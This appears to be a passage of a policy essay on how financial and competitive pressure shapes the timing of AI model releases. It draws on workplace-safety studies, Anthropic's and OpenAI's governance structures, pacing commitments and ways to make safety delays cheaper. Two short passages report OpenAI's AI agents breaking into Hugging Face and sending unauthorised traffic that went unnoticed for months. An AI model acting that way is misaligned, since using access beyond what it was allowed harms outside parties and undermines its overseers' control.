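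Strong demand pushes mines to dig faster, which is itself dangerous, but it doesn't in itself make an AI model more dangerous. A mine that stops work also doesn't lose customers to other mines, because each mine can sell everything it produces at the world price. The mining result therefore shows that strong demand can harm safety even when producers aren't competing for customers, but it leaves out much of what a lab loses by delaying a release.

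### Close to an earnings target

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and managers who expect to fall slightly short can close the gap by working staff harder or putting off maintenance. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

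That is a difference of about 12 per cent. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), which uses a sample of 868 companies, gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent after allowing for other factors.

Caskey and Ozel found that injuries peaked among companies that just met their profit forecasts, which is good evidence that the target itself matters. If busy periods had raised both profits and injuries, injuries should have been highest at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, and if a shortage of money were to blame, they should have been highest at companies that missed. Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe what managers intended, so they inferred the pressure from how profits compared with forecasts.

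EHS Today's *Are injuries still the cost of doing business at some companies* (2017) reports that the injury gap was smaller where unions were stronger, where companies did more business with the government, and where injuries raised the cost of compensation insurance. Managers seem to take more risks with safety when the consequences for the company are smaller.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University also found a link between profitability and accidents in the records of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. Each 10 per cent deviation from the goal, in either direction, made an accident 7 per cent less likely. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that higher profits went with fewer accidents. But Rose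 tested only for a steady rise or fall, which could miss a peak in the middle, and the two studies cover mostly different years and airlines.

Attention from analysts can also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's pay contract. This result and the earlier one on forecasts could both be right, since the number of analysts following a company is different from how close it is to missing their forecast. The benefit may not extend to AI labs, because analysts can look up a company's injury record but have no comparable record of how well a lab tests its models.

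A stock-market listing changes research as well. Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Because the two groups might have differed from the start, Bernstein isolated the effect of listing by using swings in the Nasdaq index after each filing, which affect whether a company goes ahead. After listing, companies produced less influential inventions of their own, as measured by patent citations, and lost some of their skilled inventors. They also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside. Bernstein didn't measure safety or the timing of launches, so the study is only weak evidence about how a listing will affect Anthropic's releases.

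Anthropic has not been public long enough to test the earnings-target findings on it, but they may also apply to private funding that depends on revenue targets, as some of Google's money for Anthropic does. Launching a model a few weeks early could bring in billions beyond the model's own sales if Anthropic were just short of a target, but would barely affect whether it got the funding if it were far above or below.

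### Rivalry without shareholders

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied haste in structural biology. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. University teams have no shareholders or earnings forecasts. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

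Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and the scientists working on them finished sooner and produced poorer structures.

Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, and found a weaker pattern. This is fairly good evidence that rivalry can cause hurried work without any pressure from investors. University scientists do face some financial pressure because they need grants and jobs, but they don't have to cover large costs by selling each result.

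Competition in structural biology resembles the winner-takes-all race in some formal models more than competition in the AI market does, because an AI lab that launches second still gets customers. Rivalry may therefore affect an ordinary AI release less than it affects work on a protein structure. The effect may be greater if a lab believes that the first to reach some level of capability will stay ahead permanently.

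Savage's chapter on the economics of airline safety concludes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that mainstream airlines differ little in how safe they are. If AI customers find it equally hard to reward better safety, a lab that tests for longer will lose sales during the delay and win few of them back through a reputation for safety.

### A lab with large reserves and large bills

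The findings on cash shortages are the hardest to apply to Anthropic at the end of 2026, because it isn't short of cash. They are more relevant to a small lab that has to raise money within months, and less relevant to Google and Meta.

However, cash reserves may protect safety less than expected. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, they found no clear link between injuries and the company's cash holdings. Injuries were still linked to debt even after they controlled for cash. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts resemble debt, so they could have a similar effect despite its cash reserves.

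In these studies, debt harms product safety mainly by leaving a company less able to pay for safety or to borrow more. Anthropic wasn't in that position at the end of 2026, but it will move closer to it from late 2027 if its revenue doesn't keep up with its compute bills.

Most of these companies harmed safety by cutting spending or overworking people, whereas the worry about AI labs is that they will release a model too soon. The mining and protein studies are more useful here because they examine what is lost by taking more time. Neither study's findings depend on a shortage of money, so they apply better to a lab with ample reserves.

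The injury and recall studies also provide little evidence about rare disasters, which are the main concern with frontier AI. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies at the time, so tight budgets can be dangerous even inside a rich company.

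Employers have a financial reason to prevent injuries to their own staff. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6 per cent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, though they caution that poor management might explain both. If companies under financial pressure neglect safety even when accidents are costly to them, an AI lab without enough assets to pay damages could have even less reason to protect outsiders.

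## Who can hold back a release, and what would make it affordable

When a lab has little financial reason to protect outsiders, it matters a lot who can hold a model back. At Anthropic that is usually the chief executive. Sharma explains that under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

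Amodei makes that decision while owning more than $20 billion of Anthropic's shares. A 4 per cent fall in the share price would cost him at least $800 million on paper, although each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Others can overrule him, but mostly indirectly.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally give up profit for its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg reports that the trustees in October were a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve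 and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. If they objected to next week's launch, they would have to persuade the board to stop it, or replace directors until the board agreed. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

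The trustees do have a direct vote in one situation. Anthropic sometimes has to justify a model by arguing that it adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This safeguard is useful because a company under competitive pressure is most likely to excuse a release by saying that its rivals are doing the same.

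The trust can also lose its board majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie. Anthropic may have changed the tie-break rule when it went public.

The founders' majority of the other shareholder votes comes from a single Class F share, which carries no right to profits. A company owned by all seven founders holds the share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

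A large enough majority of stockholders could once change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders. Outside investors can't do this alone, and any one co-founder can block it. But founders and employees could still dissolve the trust together, as Tallarita fears.

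Outside investors would also have trouble protecting the trust. To enforce its terms in court, an investor or group must have held 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and must keep them throughout the case. None of Anthropic's venture investors appeared to own more than 5 per cent of the company.

This structure protects well against shareholders who demand a launch, although there is little evidence that any have. It does much less about managers who hurry because they fear losing customers, since it puts the founders and employees who feel that pressure in charge.

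### OpenAI's safety committee

At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee has this authority under the conditions Delaware's attorney general set when she allowed the October 2025 restructuring. Those conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation appoints the directors and can replace them.

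On paper, that is stronger than anything at Anthropic, where the trust can normally act only through directors. Its weakness is the lack of separation between the foundation and the company. At the time of the restructuring, all the foundation's directors except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general for changes should its structure keep it from going public at a good price. This is only a prediction, but the committee's power would be most at risk when OpenAI is trying to list.

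### Restraint that executives chose

In 2023, OpenAI's old board fired Altman, the boldest known use of an overseer's power, but had to take him back within days. The best-known delays since then have come from company executives. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and later put off training its next model. Chief executives have shown that they can hold back a model when they want to, but nobody has publicly shown that a trust or a safety committee can make them do it.

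*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, made this complaint before the listing and also objected that the trust's terms were secret. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement with its prospectus, which resolves the objection about secrecy, but the trust still hasn't won a public dispute with shareholders or managers.

The lack of public disputes could mean that overseers are weak, or that executives listen to them before a disagreement becomes public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs could show which is true by publishing how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. A lab where challenges often change plans may never need a formal veto.

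### From a promise to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead. According to Time, Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

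Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision among its reasons.

The remaining promise may do little to constrain Anthropic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. If so, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for the promise to bind it for long.

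Kaplan is right that a lab that stops alone loses customers while its rivals keep building. But he goes too far in saying that stopping alone would help no one, because in Gan's model restraint by one lab achieves more than a quarter of what the same restraint by all three labs would.

Anthropic was soon arguing for the whole industry to slow down. By 18 August the frontier AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. That month Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that pacing means labs give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delay for a fixed period.

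On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, with AI systems helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He also wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse, which is a notable admission of indirect pressure because the company he heads was about to sell shares.

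The essay committed Anthropic to much less than its title suggests. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) counts three steps and finds that Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. The other two were requests to everyone else. Altman also agreed to the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

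In Mowshowitz's reading, the October prospectus also made any slowdown in frontier development depend on the rest of the industry. Amodei, however, promised on listing day to take as long as safety required, whatever the business pressure.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic can delay one of its own models to make it safe, as it did eleven days after the listing, and still refuse to fall permanently behind for the sake of a slower industry. The hard case would be a model that needs a year of extra work while rivals release theirs. Amodei's promise implies that Anthropic would wait, but the prospectus gives investors reason to doubt it.

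### Making a delay cheaper

Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that how long labs hold back will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers intend. Several changes would weaken the market pressures, each by reducing a different part of the cost of delay.

| Measure | What it makes cheaper | What the lab still loses |
|---|---|---|
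| A budget for a 90-day delay | Running low on cash, or missing a forecast | Sales and customers |
| Flexible compute contracts | Bills that fall due during the delay | Sales and customers |
| Release-neutral pay | The personal cost to staff who object | Everything the company loses |
| Published build and review times | Investors' suspicion that a late model is a bad one | Sales and customers |
| Common rules | Losing customers to rivals under the same rules | Some market growth, and customers who go to labs outside the rules |

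#### A 90-day budget

Sharma proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would do. The analysis would cover the compute bills that continue during the delay, obligations to customers, and the effect on cash, financial forecasts and pay. Sharma intends the 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard waiting time.

If Anthropic's customers left as quickly as OpenRouter's do, a 90-day delay would cost it about $3.6 billion in sales, or 1.5 per cent of its cash after the listing. Anthropic therefore hardly needs a special fund. Including a possible delay in its forecasts to investors would help more, because managers close to a target would have less reason to rush a release at the end of a quarter.

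A small lab does need the reserve fund. If it spends $500 million a month more than it earns, a 90-day reserve would have to hold about $1.5 billion. The lab's managers would be tempted to spend that money on chips instead, especially if rivals were doing so. The reserve would work better if the board alone could approve spending from it.

#### Contracts that can bend

Being able to cancel a compute contract wouldn't help a lab much with its fixed compute bills during a short delay. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice. If it gave notice on the first day of a twelve-week delay, it would still pay for the whole delay, and soon afterwards it would lose chips that it needed for the launch.

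The right to pay later would be more useful. Broadcom already accepts notes in place of some of Anthropic's rent. At the normal interest rate of 9 per cent, postponing $1 billion for 90 days would cost about $22 million. Suppliers could also extend the deadlines for revenue targets, such as the ones attached to Google's funding, by the length of any safety delay. A lab that delayed a model would then lose some sales but not an instalment of funding.

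Suppliers would charge for this, and some couldn't offer it easily because lenders financed their chips expecting a fixed rent. Labs would also be tempted to describe every late launch as a safety delay, so an outside evaluator might have to confirm the reason before the extension took effect.

#### Pay that doesn't depend on the launch

Rosenbacke and colleagues want somebody to challenge each important decision before the lab makes it, and they don't want that person's pay or promotion to depend on the outcome. They compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

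Removing launch bonuses would be easy. Shares are a bigger problem, because a tester who holds millions of dollars' worth loses money if a delay lowers the price, even if their salary is fixed. Paying testers only in cash would solve this, but they might leave for a lab that offers shares. Shares that staff can't sell for several years are a reasonable compromise, since a few weeks' delay should have little effect on their eventual value, but a serious accident could reduce it a lot.

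#### Two published clocks

*Who Can Say No?* also asks labs to publish two numbers for each new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review it had defined in advance. Before either period begins, the lab would publish a list of what it must finish before taking the next step.

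The July break-in shows why the second number matters. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit two months later. A lab that releases a new flagship every two months could launch a model before it understood the warning signs from the previous one.

The published list probably matters more than the clocks. OpenAI launched Astra before the UK's AI Security Institute had finished an important test. If that test had been on a public list, OpenAI would have had to wait or explain why it was going ahead.

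Publishing these numbers wouldn't recover any lost sales. It might reassure investors that a late model was still under review and hadn't failed, which would lower the cost of raising money during a delay. A lab could cheat by starting the build clock late or by making the review very narrow. The paper acknowledges that a long review can also be a poor one. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in labs adopting the idea. However, a lab could try it cheaply without waiting for anyone else.

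#### Rules for every lab

Common rules are the only measure here that addresses the largest part of the cost, losing customers to rivals. By the earlier estimate for a market that isn't growing, they would cut the cost of a twelve-week delay by more than two thirds.

Toner's idea of pacing would require every lab to meet the same safety standard before launching a model, rather than wait a fixed period. The labs that prepare best could launch first, which rewards safety work. But the others would lose customers while they caught up, and would press for a lower standard. A fixed waiting period keeps the labs in the same order but delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

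Labs could begin by signing a contract that limits training and release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the limits should take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as in many treaties, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind. A lab could still withdraw or move the work abroad if stopping would be expensive. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break competition law unless a government approves the arrangement.

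Legislation would be harder to escape. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing itself. But a national law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and Amodei has acknowledged that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies will slow down.

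### Evaluators with desks, and the White House Accord

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei gave a good reason for this in his September essay. Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In October Anthropic gave this access to six members of METR's staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which it can ask to delay publication.

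Embedding evaluators in a lab should reduce the delay that careful testing adds to a launch. The evaluators can design their tests while the lab is still training the model, instead of starting a week or two before the launch, so the launch has to wait only for the final checks. They can also see whether the lab moved a launch date or dropped a test to meet it, which outsiders almost never can.

Evaluators can't make the lab wait. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from asking questions to giving orders. An evaluator who thinks a model needs another month can tell the lab and later the public, but a report that comes out after the launch can't delay it.

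The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

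These commitments cover staff, audits and internal controls, and none of those reported sets a minimum time for testing. An audit might not change the timetable if the auditor checks only whether a lab followed its own procedures. For example, a lab whose procedures give outside evaluators three days could pass by showing that it had followed them.

The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards included a minimum testing period, it would apply to all the largest American labs at once and remove much of the penalty for waiting. Because the accord is voluntary, a lab could still leave it when a delay became expensive.
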